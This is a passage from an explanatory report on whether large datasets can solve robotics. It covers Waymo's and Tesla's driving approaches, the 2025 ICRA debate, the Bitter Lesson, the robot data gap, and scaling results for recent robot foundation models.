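A second type of sensor can replace a great deal of data. Suppose the cameras miss one hazard in 10,000 and the lidar also misses one in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss only one hazard in 100 million. Matching that with cameras alone would require cutting their errors 10,000-fold, which takes 100 million times the data if each halving of errors takes four times the data. The benefit is smaller in practice, because heavy rain affects both sensors and neither can detect what a police officer wants the car to do. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that a higher share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark, even though lidar and radar don't need light. But robotaxis may do more of their driving at night, and Teoh and colleagues had no figures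 to check this.

Tesla relies on cameras. In early 2024 it replaced about 300,000 lines of hand-written code with an end-to-end network trained on video from its customers' cars. Musk argues that people drive with their eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. In 2019 he called lidar "a fool's errand", and he has since argued that extra sensors make a car less safe because the computer has to choose between conflicting readings. Tesla also expects its approach to be cheaper and to work on any road, since it doesn't depend on expensive sensors or detailed maps. It can collect far more data than Waymo because millions of customers drive its cars, an advantage that became central to the 2025 debate among roboticists.

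Musk's point about eyes is the same kind of argument as Sutskever's about neurons. It makes it likely that some camera-based network could drive as well as a person, but not that Tesla can find that network with a practical amount of data. Musk's estimates of the amount needed have grown. In 2016 he expected regulators around the world to require about 6 billion miles. By the end of 2025 Tesla's customers had driven more than 7 billion miles with its system while supervising it. In January 2026 Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion, and he gave the long tail as the reason.

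Tesla opened its robotaxi service in part of Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. In January 2026 it began to offer some rides without the employee. The news site Electrek estimated the following month that the service had reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, nearly all with an employee on board. That is about 17 crashes per million miles, including minor contact. The closest comparable figure for Waymo is the 6.0 collisions of any severity per million miles that it reported in California in the third quarter of 2026. The reporting rules and cities differ, and 14 crashes are too few for a firm comparison.

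Tesla's service was still much smaller than Waymo's in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish enough data on how far their driverless cars travel. Tesla may have improved a lot since its first months in Austin, but outsiders can't show from public data that its unsupervised cars are safer than human drivers.

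Waymo is ahead of Tesla even though Tesla's customers have driven more than 25 times as far as Waymo's driverless cars, which is evidence that scale alone is not enough at present. This doesn't prove that lidar or maps made the difference, because Waymo also started earlier, chose its cities carefully and tested for years with employees at the wheel. Waymo's cars also depend on large trained networks, and its own study found that such networks drove better with more data and computing power, so its success doesn't show that hand-written rules work better. Tesla also relied on more than a network in Austin, where it used employees and a limited service area. The record so far favours combining scale with engineering, but a camera-only fleet with a safety record like Waymo's would be strong evidence that scale can replace much of the engineering.

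Remote help gives some idea of how far the networks still are from driving alone. Hubbard reports that in the third quarter of 2026, remote staff in California helped Waymo's cars 161,824 times, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. Many of these requests may be routine, and unnecessary ones reflect caution. But the rate was the same as in the previous quarter, although the fleet drove 18% further.

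## The 2025 debate on whether data will solve robotics

Tesla could record billions of miles of driving because its customers had already bought the cars. Hardly anyone owns a robot that cooks or folds laundry, so the developers of such robots have to pay for nearly every hour of training data. Six roboticists debated "Data will Solve Robotics and Automation: True or False?" on 22 May 2025 in Atlanta, at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), the largest research conference in robotics (ICRA, *Keynote Sessions*, 2025). Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, moderated. Science Robotics published a written version in August, *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025).

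Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT spoke for data. Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland, Frank Park of Seoul National University and Leslie Kaelbling of MIT spoke for mathematical models and built-in structure. Grassmann (2025), in *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, explains that each speaker had three minutes to argue an assigned side, then moved gradually towards a personal opinion. The opening speeches were therefore one-sided, and Grassmann thinks all six speakers favour some mixture of the two approaches.

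Accounts differ on what Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued. Grassmann counts three speakers on each side and reports that Garg opened in favour of data, while MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes him as arguing for a combination. He may well have done both, given the format. Most of the live audience leaned towards "False", according to Wang (2025), who attended and leaned the same way.

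### What the speakers meant by a model

In the debate, a "model" usually meant a description of the robot and its surroundings that people work out from geometry and physics. Suppose a robot arm has an upper part of length a and a forearm of length b, and its hand must reach a point at distance d from the shoulder. The elbow must then bend away from straight by an angle θ for which

cos θ = (d² − a² − b²) / (2ab)

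With a = 0.4 m, b = 0.3 m and d = 0.5 m, the right-hand side is zero, so the elbow bends by 90 degrees. Engineers call this calculation inverse kinematics, and it works for every point within reach without training. A network could learn to approximate it from thousands of examples, but there would be little reason to train one.

Nobody has a comparable formula for picking up a crumpled towel. The "data" side of the debate represented what Amato and colleagues call model-free methods, which train a network on a large set of demonstrations without specifying which regularities it should learn.

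### The speeches for data

Rus argued that physics gives clean models of controlled environments, but that the models' assumptions fail elsewhere. Her laboratory has volunteers wear sensors while they chop vegetables, pour liquids and assemble meals. The sensors record joint and muscle movements, gaze and fingertip pressure. Robots trained on these recordings learn, among other things, how to recover when an ingredient slips. According to Grassmann, Rus called transformers unsuitable for robots and preferred state-space models, a type of network that keeps a running memory and needs less data. Most developers of large robot models have continued to use transformers.

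Tedrake's example was a two-armed robot with simple grippers that learned to core and slice apples. The apples varied in size, shape and firmness, and the robot adjusted its grip and its cuts. Engineers used to program recovery from errors by hand, but Tedrake said that the robot began to recover without such programming as his team added demonstrations of more tasks. He compared this to the robustness that appeared in language and vision models as their training data grew. However, an apple-slicing demonstration doesn't give a failure rate. Tedrake also said that transferring a language model to a robot was not enough without sensors for force and touch, and that solving robotics might take decades.

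Garg opened by arguing that large datasets had given robotics a common foundation for the first time in years, after the field had split into many communities with their own methods. He thought experiments had to come before theory for complex tasks, because researchers who tried to write down every constraint first would never get started. He also argued for combining data with physics-based models, citing robots that handle objects together with people or other robots. Those trained only on raw data struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could have predicted.

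### The speeches for models

Billard argued that language and vision were poor guides to robotics because real robot data is scarce, simulators are limited and physical tasks vary endlessly. She compared a dataset to a library, where another copy of a book already on the shelf adds nothing, and said that a student learns more from a few good examples than from many similar ones. She therefore considered scaling wasteful. Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and Beetz (2025) had made a milder version of the point in *A roadmap for AI in robotics*. They acknowledged the hope that rapid progress in AI would carry over to robots, but pointed out that engineers had used learning algorithms to control robots for decades.

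When somebody asked how much fluid dynamics a bird knows, Billard replied that the bird has a model of it in its brain, though not one written in equations. Her answer makes her position easier to defend but much closer to the other side's, since a trained network may also contain that kind of model.

Kaelbling worried mainly about safety. Without a model, she said, engineers risk building systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Goldberg recalled a demonstration in which a robot arm, controlled entirely by engineered models, shaved the roboticist Sami Haddadin with a razor. Goldberg jokingly proposed a data-driven version for the following year. An engineer who limits the force of an arm can calculate the most harm it will do, whereas a network's developer can mostly offer only results from past trials.

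Park objected to the cost of enormous data centres and of paying people to record demonstrations by hand. He also warned that a robot that handles more than 99 percent of situations can still cause a disaster in the rest. If developers add all the assumptions from physics that would prevent this, he said, the result is no longer a foundation model, meaning a large network trained on broad data for many uses.

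The two sides were closer than the motion suggests. They disagreed about how much people should build in. Kaelbling described intelligence as a combination of data and priors, meaning assumptions in place before any data arrives, and asked what the right trade-off was. A member of the audience asked about synthetic data, which is hard to place on either side because a simulator produces it from equations that somebody wrote.

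Sutskever's 2015 counting argument implies that a learner needs about a tenth as many examples if correct assumptions cut the number of functions it must choose among from 2^(320 million) to 2^(32 million). But a wrong assumption can exclude the right function, and then no amount of data will help. For example, a model built on the assumption that all objects are rigid cannot represent how a towel folds.

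### The Bitter Lesson and a reply

The best-known argument against building human knowledge into a system comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) observed that researchers usually treat their computing power as fixed, which makes adding human knowledge look like the only way to improve a system. But computing becomes much cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical project, and methods that can keep using more of it then perform better. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning.

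Sutton's evidence comes from the history of AI. In 1997, deep search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same pattern followed in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, trained networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first, then stopped helping and even hindered progress. Sutton concluded that developers should build in only the means of discovering structure, and leave out their own ideas about space, objects or symmetry.

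His argument fits robots less well than board games, because a faster computer can play more games of Go per hour but can't speed up a robot's practice with a real towel. The lesson applies to handling objects only as far as computing can replace physical practice, for example through simulation or by learning more from each recording.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that the successes Sutton listed still relied on human ingenuity, but applied it in a different place. Convolutional networks recognise a cat anywhere in a picture because people designed them to treat every position alike. People also choose the network's architecture and training method, and prepare and label the data.

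Brooks's example was a stop sign with tape on it, which one network for self-driving cars classified as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. A person would know that stop signs are red. But the colour a camera records also depends on the light, and tens of millions of training pictures had not taught the network to correct for this. He thought that creating a dataset to teach it would just be another way of building the knowledge in. He wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including labour and electricity. He wrote that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

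Later developments support both Sutton and Brooks. Vision transformers have far fewer built-in assumptions about position than convolutional networks, yet they overtook convolutional networks, as Sutton would have predicted. But they needed hundreds of millions of images to do so, which is the kind of drawback Brooks had in mind. Built-in structure is therefore most valuable while data is scarce, as it is in robotics. Teleoperation also fits Brooks's description, since people still supply the skill, by operating the robot instead of programming it.

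### What people don't write down

Roboticists had argued about the same question at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2023. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will Scaling Solve Robotics?* (2024), the most common argument for scaling was that it had worked for vision and language, where large models had recently solved problems that seemed intractable three or four years before. A panel at the conference discussed where that analogy might fail. *Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) 2023 Note* (Kim, 2023) summarises the discussion, including several arguments missing from the accounts of the ICRA debate.

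Sergey Levine of Berkeley pointed out that people use language to tell each other things they don't already know. They have little reason to explain what everybody knows, such as how it feels to have an arm and move it, so even an enormous collection of text may contain little of this knowledge, which robots lack. Levine added that predicting what comes next is different from choosing the action that best achieves a goal. He expected robots to need planning or reinforcement learning on top of prediction.

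Jeannette Bohg accepted that a network could in principle learn any task from enough samples, so she granted the existence and learning readings of "can solve". She thought it was better to ask which tasks need more samples than anyone could feasibly collect, and she doubted that even a million recorded attempts would be diverse enough. She also expected new touch sensors and robot hands to make a big difference.

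Ed Johns said the engineers face a difficulty in fine handling tasks, because even the best roboticists don't know which features of the scene a program should use. He still thought that combining analytical methods with learned behaviour could be a breakthrough, because some parts of a physical task are easy to calculate and there is no point in learning them from scratch.

### The 100,000-year data gap

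Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, tried to quantify the shortage that Billard and Bohg described. He estimated that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train large vision-language models. He credited Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence with the conversion from data to years.

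A rough check on text alone gives a similar figure. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 131 million words a year and 13 trillion words, or about 17 trillion tokens, in 100,000 years. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens.

For robots, Goldberg counted recordings that combine video with the robot's own movements. The largest such dataset he knew of held about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as a language model is trained on would take about 100,000 years.

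Goldberg presents this as an argument about timing. He accepts Sutton's lesson and believes end-to-end learning will eventually overtake engineered methods and produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts the public and investors will wait for it. In a January 2026 interview with Jim Euchner, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), he still saw a massive shortage of data, especially for dexterous work.

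### Ways to record a skill

Developers have several ways of closing the gap besides simulation, which Goldberg considers unreliable for handling objects. Each of them leaves out something that a robot needs:

| Method | What it records | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Video and the position of every motor on a real robot | Contact forces, and much variety of places |
| Hand-held or wearable grippers | Video from the gripper and its path through real rooms | The robot's own arm, and often the strength of the grip |
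| Head-camera video | Ordinary activities of many people in many places | Forces, exact finger positions and whatever the hands hide |
| Working fleets | The robot's movements and their results | Unfamiliar tasks |

Cheaper equipment has lowered the cost of the first two methods. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay by a roboticist who used to favour planning and separately engineered modules, credits two inventions, ALOHA and UMI. With ALOHA, a person moves a pair of small arms by hand and two robot arms copy the motion. A mobile version costs a little over $30,000, about the price of a single research arm some years earlier. UMI is a hand-held gripper with a camera, which someone can use to record a task in a kitchen or a shop without bringing a robot.

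The drawback is that a person's arm guides the gripper, so it may pass through positions the robot's arm cannot reach or move faster than the robot's motors allow. Like any video, the recording also lacks the strength of the grip. Adding pressure sensors, as Rus's laboratory does, recovers some of this information but makes the equipment more expensive and more awkward to wear.

Head cameras are the easiest to use on a large scale. At the 2023 conference, Kristen Grauman described Ego4D, a collection of 3,670 hours of daily life filmed by 931 people in 74 places, with about 13 written sentences per minute describing what the wearers were doing. A network can learn from this what people do and in what order, such as fetching a pot before filling it, but the exact finger movements are much harder to recover. Goldberg says the same of YouTube videos, which he estimates total 35,000 years. Calculating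 precise three-dimensional movement from flat pictures is an unsolved problem, and he notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Robots could also practise alone. At the 2023 conference, Chelsea Finn described RoboFuME, in which a robot first learns from existing recordings and a few demonstrations of a new task, then improves by trial and error. A vision-language model classifies each attempt as a success or failure from the camera images. Without this practice, performance dropped significantly. Like DAgger, the practice exposes the network to its own mistakes. But a person or the robot still has to put the objects back after each attempt, and the model must be able to distinguish success from failure in the images.

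### The data flywheel

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are general-purpose and collecting data from them. He calls the necessary methods "good old-fashioned engineering". Engineers divide the task into modules, such as locating an object, planning a path and controlling the motors, and can test and repair each one separately. Learned networks handle the parts that nobody can program. Once the robot is reliable enough for paying customers, engineers use its recordings to improve it and help it learn related skills, which brings in more customers and more data. Developers call this loop a data flywheel.

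He gives two examples, Waymo and Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded that sorts packages. Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years' worth of data. Ambi then used the data to help its robots stack packages, a very different skill from sorting. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help.

These figures imply about seven seconds per package, or roughly 500 packages an hour. If "a few" means three, the machines drop about one package in 170. That rate is good enough for a warehouse with staff nearby, but it would be too high for a robot handling wine glasses.

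They also show that the number of hours alone is a poor measure of how useful a dataset is. Ambi had 22 times as much data as the largest teleoperation dataset in Goldberg's comparison, but nobody would expect a robot to learn to cook from data on handling packages. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, from the same newsletter as the essay on ALOHA and UMI, makes this the main objection to the flywheel. Customers want robots that succeed at least 97% to 99.9% of the time. The easiest way to achieve this is to restrict the task, but then the robot soon stops collecting new kinds of data. *Moneyball for Physical AI* likewise argues that the jobs robots can do today are those with the least variety, and compares counting hours to judging baseball players by batting average.

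The flywheel also slows as a robot improves, because there are fewer failures to learn from. A machine that handles 500 packages an hour and drops one in 170 fails about three times an hour. At one drop in 10,000, it fails once every 20 hours. The essay on deployment cites a nut-inserting robot whose success rate Xiaomi raised from 90.2% to 98% in about four months, and each further gain is likely to be harder.

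The essay shows how much is left to explore by counting the numbers needed to describe a scene. A mobile robot with two arms needs 18: three for its place and direction on the floor, one for the height of its body, six for each hand and one for each gripper. Every loose object adds six more. With ten possible values for each number and N objects, there are 10^(18+6N) situations. One object gives 10^24, and ten give 10^78, close to the number of atoms in the known universe.

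This calculation rules out trying every possibility, but it gives little indication of how much data a network needs. By the same method, a tiny colour picture with 3,072 numbers has 10^3072 versions, yet networks learn to classify such pictures almost perfectly from 50,000 examples. The essay notes that only a small part of the space is useful. The data required depends largely on how regular that part is, which counting dimensions doesn't measure.

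The objection to the flywheel is strongest for factories and weakest for jobs with constant variety, such as driving and housework. Waymo's expansion is the best evidence that a flywheel can work, although Tesla's billions of supervised miles did not by themselves produce a driverless car. The essay mentions Weave Robotics and 1X, whose staff can take over a household robot remotely when it gets stuck. Each takeover provides a demonstration of something the robot couldn't do.

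### Redoing the sum

Goldberg's figure of one year soon became outdated, because developers began to train robot models on hundreds of thousands of hours of handling objects. A dataset of 500,000 hours is about 57 years long. How quickly it could reach 100,000 years depends almost entirely on whether the rate of collection stays constant or grows:

| Starting point | Growth | Time to reach 100,000 years of data |
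|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year of data per year | 100,000 years |
| 57 years | 10,000 hours per week | 1,700 years |
| 57 years | Total doubles every year | 10.8 years |
| 57 years | Total doubles every six months | 5.4 years |

Ten thousand hours a week is about 59 years of data per year, so closing the remaining gap at that rate would take roughly 1,700 years. If the amount of data kept doubling instead, closing the gap would take log₂(100,000/57), or about 10.8, doublings.

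The data can't keep doubling without a great many people or robots. In its last six months, the fastest schedule requires 50,000 years of new data, or about 438 million hours. A full-time worker records at most about 1,000 hours in that time, so more than 400,000 people would be needed. At $20 an hour, wages for the whole dataset would come to about $18 billion. If each of those workers also needed a $30,000 robot, that would add roughly $13 billion. The project would be very large but physically possible, with a cost comparable to that of a few big factories. Using head cameras or hand-held grippers would be cheaper because each worker wouldn't need a robot. Goldberg's 100,000 years is therefore a good measure of the data shortage in 2025, but the shortage could end much sooner than that figure suggests.

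### What an hour is worth

The calculation also assumes that an hour of reading and an hour of robot motion are worth the same. A person reads about 20,000 tokens in an hour, while a two-armed robot with 14 motors, recorded 50 times a second, produces about 2.5 million numbers, even without video. If each number counts as one token, a robot dataset would match the 17 trillion tokens of text after about 7 million hours, or 800 years. Counting this way instead of in hours shrinks the gap more than a hundredfold.

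The smaller figure isn't more accurate, since a motor's position hardly changes in a fiftieth of a second and most of those numbers can be predicted from the ones before. An hour of data is useful to the extent that it reduces the robot's errors on the tasks its owner cares about, and this depends on what is already in the dataset. By Billard's argument, the thousandth hour of folding the same towel would barely improve the robot, while the first hour in an unfamiliar kitchen may help a great deal.

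An hour of recorded human hand motion also differs from an hour of robot motion. In an essay on substitute data, Levine argued that recordings of people and simulations should supplement real robot data, not replace it. A network can learn from a human hand only what also applies to a gripper. A more capable network can better tell the two apart, and may carry over less from one to the other. Hiding the difference from the network doesn't solve the problem, because it also removes details the network could have used. If Levine is right, 500,000 hours from hand-held grippers are less useful than the same number of hours from robots, but how much less has to be measured for each kind of task.

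Robots may not need as much data as language models. Their developers usually start from a vision-language model that can already recognise a mug and interpret "put it in the sink", so the robot data mainly has to teach movement. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) also combined results from 327 papers and found that robot models improved with data, size and computing power along power laws, and faster than language models did. This is encouraging, but the papers used different robots, tasks and definitions of success, and many of the tasks were simple ones where early progress is easy.

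Most of that evidence concerns average scores. In *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, jimchris argues that a general-purpose robot also needs scaling to reliably improve performance in unfamiliar situations, and that the evidence for this is much weaker in robotics than in language. Small changes affect robots more. A language model can treat two words for the same drawer handle as interchangeable, but a robot may need a different grip, angle and pull for a slightly different handle. 100,000 years of data could be too little if every new handle needs its own demonstrations, but far less would be enough if a robot that has opened a few thousand drawers can open almost any other.

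## Robot models trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of handling objects

The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of in 2025 held about one year of recordings. In November 2025, six months after the debate in Atlanta, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from the American start-up Generalist AI, announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects, or about 31 years. Generalist AI had half a million hours by April 2026, and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi had more than 100,000 by July. Models trained on this much data are the best evidence so far that large networks can learn physical work as well as perception, but developers produced nearly all the results by testing their own models on tasks they chose.

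### From camera image to motor command

Most large robot models are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion weights and turns images into movement as follows:

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply the current pictures and a few seconds of earlier ones. A vision network converts them into tokens, which here are lists of numbers, and compresses the earlier pictures so that they add no extra tokens.
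2. A vision-language model with 4 billion weights combines these tokens with the positions of the robot's joints and a written prompt, such as "peel vegetables". Physical Intelligence started from Google's Gemma 3, which had already learned from text and pictures.
3. A smaller network with 860 million weights, the action expert, uses the larger network's internal activations to produce the next 50 movement commands. For most of the robots, that is one second of movement.
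4. An ordinary controller drives the motors towards each commanded position. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new set based on newer pictures.

The action expert must handle demonstrations of the same task done in different ways. If half the demonstrators move a gripper 10 centimetres to the left of a vase and the other half move it 10 centimetres to the right, a network that minimises the average squared error will output the mean of the two, and the gripper will hit the vase.

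Developers therefore use a method called flow matching. They mix a recorded movement a with random noise ε as x = τa + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1. Given x, τ and the scene, the network learns to output a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. To act, it starts from fresh noise and takes five steps, adding a fifth of its latest output at each one. Depending on the noise, the gripper goes to the left or the right of the vase, but rarely into it.

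Training usually has two or three stages. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) first pretrained its model on recordings from hand-held grippers. A vision-language model described what had changed in the scene in each clip, which took about two weeks for the whole collection. The second stage trained the robot model on about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data with ordinary instructions, so that it could control real arms and do what people asked. The data describes each movement relative to the gripper's current position, so moving forward looks the same whether a person or a large robot arm does it. A third stage, fine-tuning, adds a few hours of demonstrations of one task.

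Generalist AI trained its second model, GEN-1, from scratch on physical recordings instead of starting from a vision-language model. The company argues that robotics had borrowed from language and vision because it lacked enough physical data.

### Laws for prediction error

Developers usually measure progress by prediction error. They give the network a recording it has not trained on, let it predict the next movements, and calculate the average squared difference between its predictions and what the person did. This is an open-loop test, so it needs no robot and costs little.

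Generalist AI pretrained copies of GEN-0 on different amounts of data, then trained each copy further on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data lowered the error on all 16, following the law

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the pretraining data, and D_c and α are fitted constants. This is the scaling law from the beginning without the irreducible error term, so the curve falls towards zero as D grows. It may fit the measured range well, but it can't hold for arbitrarily large D, because people do the same task in slightly different ways and no network can predict which way the next person will choose.

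The law also holds only for large enough networks. Models with 1 billion weights stopped improving early, however much data they received, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist AI notes that researchers had seen language models stall like this only at around 10 million weights. The company suggests that movement, which people find effortless, needs a larger network than text does before more data helps.

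Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, found a different law for video of people at work. They used 20,854 hours from head cameras, mostly filmed in homes, shops and workshops, and software estimated the wrist and finger movements from the pictures. Models trained on 1,000 to 20,000 hours followed

L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln D

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but it is probably in thousands of hours, because otherwise the formula would give a negative error above about 3,000 hours. If so, the error falls from 0.024 with 1,000 hours of data to 0.015 with 20,000, or by about 0.002 each time the data doubles.

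The fit is almost perfect, but it uses only five dataset sizes. This law can't continue forever either, because the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours. A power law through the same two endpoints differs from it by less than 3% throughout the measured range, but predicts an error about two and a half times as large at a million hours.

### Predicting larger models

A better test of a scaling law is to fit it to small models and see whether it predicts large ones. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues did this in *RoboJEPA* (October 2026) with a world model, which predicts how the scene will change after a given action. To plan, the robot tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. The error is in predicting the scene instead of a person's movements, and the law relates it to computing power C instead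 of data.

Zholus and colleagues fitted four formulas to models with up to 2 billion weights, then checked the predictions against models with 4 and 8 billion. An ordinary power law with a constant exponent missed by 0.0020 on recordings of real robots and by 0.0037 in simulated kitchens. The best formula missed by only 0.0006 and 0.0014:

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C)

The exponent in this formula changes as C grows. With the constants fitted for real robots, using ten times the compute divides the removable part of the error by about 1.9 when starting from 10^20 operations, and by about 3 from 10^22.

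The better formula, in which the exponent changes, also gives a higher irreducible error. It implies that about 2% of the remaining error was still removable for the largest training run, while the ordinary power law implies about 17%. Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models were close to saturation with the data and compute they had. A developer who relied on the ordinary law might have paid for a much larger model that was only slightly better.

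But the irreducible error, E, came partly from the training method. Its fitted value fell when Zholus and colleagues used sharper pictures and trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, working from their own predictions.

### From prediction error to completed tasks

Lower prediction error is useful only if the robot also gets better at its tasks, and in Zheng and colleagues' experiment it did. They fine-tuned each model on five tasks for a robot hand with 22 joints, including taking one card from a deck, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000, closely following the fall in prediction error. The score gives partial credit, for example 0.1 for picking up the syringe, so 0.71 doesn't mean that the robot finished 71% of its attempts.

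Guo and colleagues measured finished tasks in places the robot had never seen. The robot put away shoes, packed a bag, organised a table and tidied a sofa. Its training had covered these tasks, but not these rooms or the particular objects. The scaling tests used about 20,000 hours of the pretraining data, and every model then received the same training on robot data:

| Weights | Hours of pretraining on movement | Success rate |
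|---|---|---|
| 5.1 billion | None | 26% |
| 5.1 billion | 2,500 | 53% |
| 5.1 billion | 10,000 | 69% |
| 5.1 billion | 20,000 | 75% |
| 2.6 billion | 20,000 | 61% |
| 10.5 billion | 20,000 | 79% |

Pretraining helped most with the shoes, where success rose from zero to 75%. This is strong evidence for the optimists, because the robot worked better in unfamiliar homes even though the extra recordings were made by people with hand-held grippers.

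The table also shows that prediction error can understate the benefit of larger models. Model size had little effect on prediction error, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the amount of data was the main bottleneck. But between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, each doubling of model size raised the task completion rate by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for each doubling of the data. The number of attempts was probably small, though, so the difference between 75% and 79% may be due to chance.

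Zholus and colleagues found a sharper mismatch between prediction and performance. In simple simulated tasks, such as reaching a position, both the models' predictions and their performance improved with more compute. When a kitchen appliance blocked the direct path, performance was only weakly linked to compute, and a model with 300 million weights beat one with a billion. Training on longer predictions restored the pattern. In another test, which required pushing an object towards a target, no model succeeded until training reached about 10^22 operations, so a robot's abilities can jump suddenly while its prediction error falls smoothly.

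Such mismatches can arise because an average counts every moment equally, even though a few moments decide whether the task succeeds. Suppose a robot spends 95% of its time moving through the air and 5% making contact, with the same average error in both. If a new model halves the error in the air and doubles it at contact, the overall average falls by more than 40%, but the robot drops more objects. Compounding errors can also cause a mismatch, as they probably did with Nvidia's driving networks.

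Generalist AI measures both a model's prediction error and how closely its movements resemble those a person might make. It used these measures to compare pretraining datasets from different suppliers and collection methods. On dexterous tasks, one mixture gave a prediction error about 3% higher than another from the same supplier but scored about 8% better on resemblance. The company found that models with this combination of scores tend to produce more varied movements, which can make them better starting points for reinforcement learning than models with lower prediction error.

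### From 75% to 99%

Guo and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the exponent that determines how much data reliability requires. Failures fell from 47% to 25% as the pretraining data grew eightfold, which gives an exponent of about 0.3. The last doubling alone, which cut failures from 31% to 25%, gives about the same value. If the trend continued, the full 100,000 hours would raise success to about 85%. Reaching 99% would take about 800 million hours, or 40,000 times the most data tested. That is about 90,000 years, close to Goldberg's 100,000, but the agreement is a coincidence, and an estimate from so few measurements could be far off.

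There is a much cheaper way to reach 99% on a particular task, which is to practise it. Generalist AI did this with GEN-1 in April 2026, using about an hour of robot data for each task. The company gives success rates for three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
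| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The model without pretraining was otherwise a version of GEN-0, so the rise from 19% to 64% is a fairly clean measure of the effect of pretraining. The pretraining data contained no robots, only people wearing or holding recording devices, so the model had to learn both the task and how to control the robot's body from an hour of examples.

The rise from 64% to 99% is weaker evidence for scale. The dataset grew 1.9-fold between the two models, which at a scaling exponent of 0.5 would cut a failure rate of 36% to about 26%. Reaching 1% through data alone would require an exponent of almost 6, and scaling laws usually have exponents below 1. Success might have jumped once the movements became accurate enough, as it did in the pushing test. But GEN-1 also used more compute, reinforcement learning, guidance from people and new ways of running the model, and these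 probably account for much of the gain.

Generalist AI also filmed long runs without human help, including 200 boxes and 1,800 packed blocks in a row. If there were no failures in these runs, the failure rate is below about 1.5% for the boxes and 0.2% for the blocks with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for deaths in driverless cars. The robots are reliable partly because they recover from mistakes. In a task with car parts, when a washer slipped in its grip, the robot put it down and picked it up again, or used its other hand to adjust it.

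GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, nearly three times as fast as earlier models. At that speed, 300 boxes an hour, a 1% failure rate means three spoiled boxes an hour. A packing line with staff nearby can tolerate that, as Ambi's customers tolerate dropped packages. Generalist AI says some of the tasks it tried don't reach a 99% success rate, and others would need more than 99% to be useful.

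### One demonstration

An hour of data per task is little for a factory but too much for a household, where a robot may need a new skill every day. In November 2025, Sutskever said that getting a robot to pick up a skill as fast as a person seemed very out of reach. Nine months later, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a robot that could attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds.

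GEN-1.5 has a 30-second memory of what its sensors recorded and how it moved. An operator can put a demonstration into this memory, like an example in a chatbot's prompt, and the robot tries the task with the model's weights unchanged. On ten short tasks, such as unscrewing a jar lid, opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. Ten small adjustments to the weights, based on five minutes of demonstrations, raised the average to 83%. These adjustments changed the weights by less than 0.15%, so the model must already have had most of the skill.

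Generalist AI did not train GEN-1.5 to learn from examples in its memory, and doesn't know why it can. The company suggests that the model picked this up from repetitive work, in which the next few seconds often resemble the last few. After more than eight months of training, the model's prediction error was still falling.

The robot could also depart from its examples. After five minutes of demonstrations of how to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, it did the sweeping with a banana. When given a dustpan, it used it to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. In 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026), a Chinese press report, Jim Fan of Nvidia suggests that such recoveries and changes of method may come from leaving people's fumbles and corrections in the training data. That would fit the theory of imitation learning, in which recordings that include recoveries are more useful than flawless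 ones.

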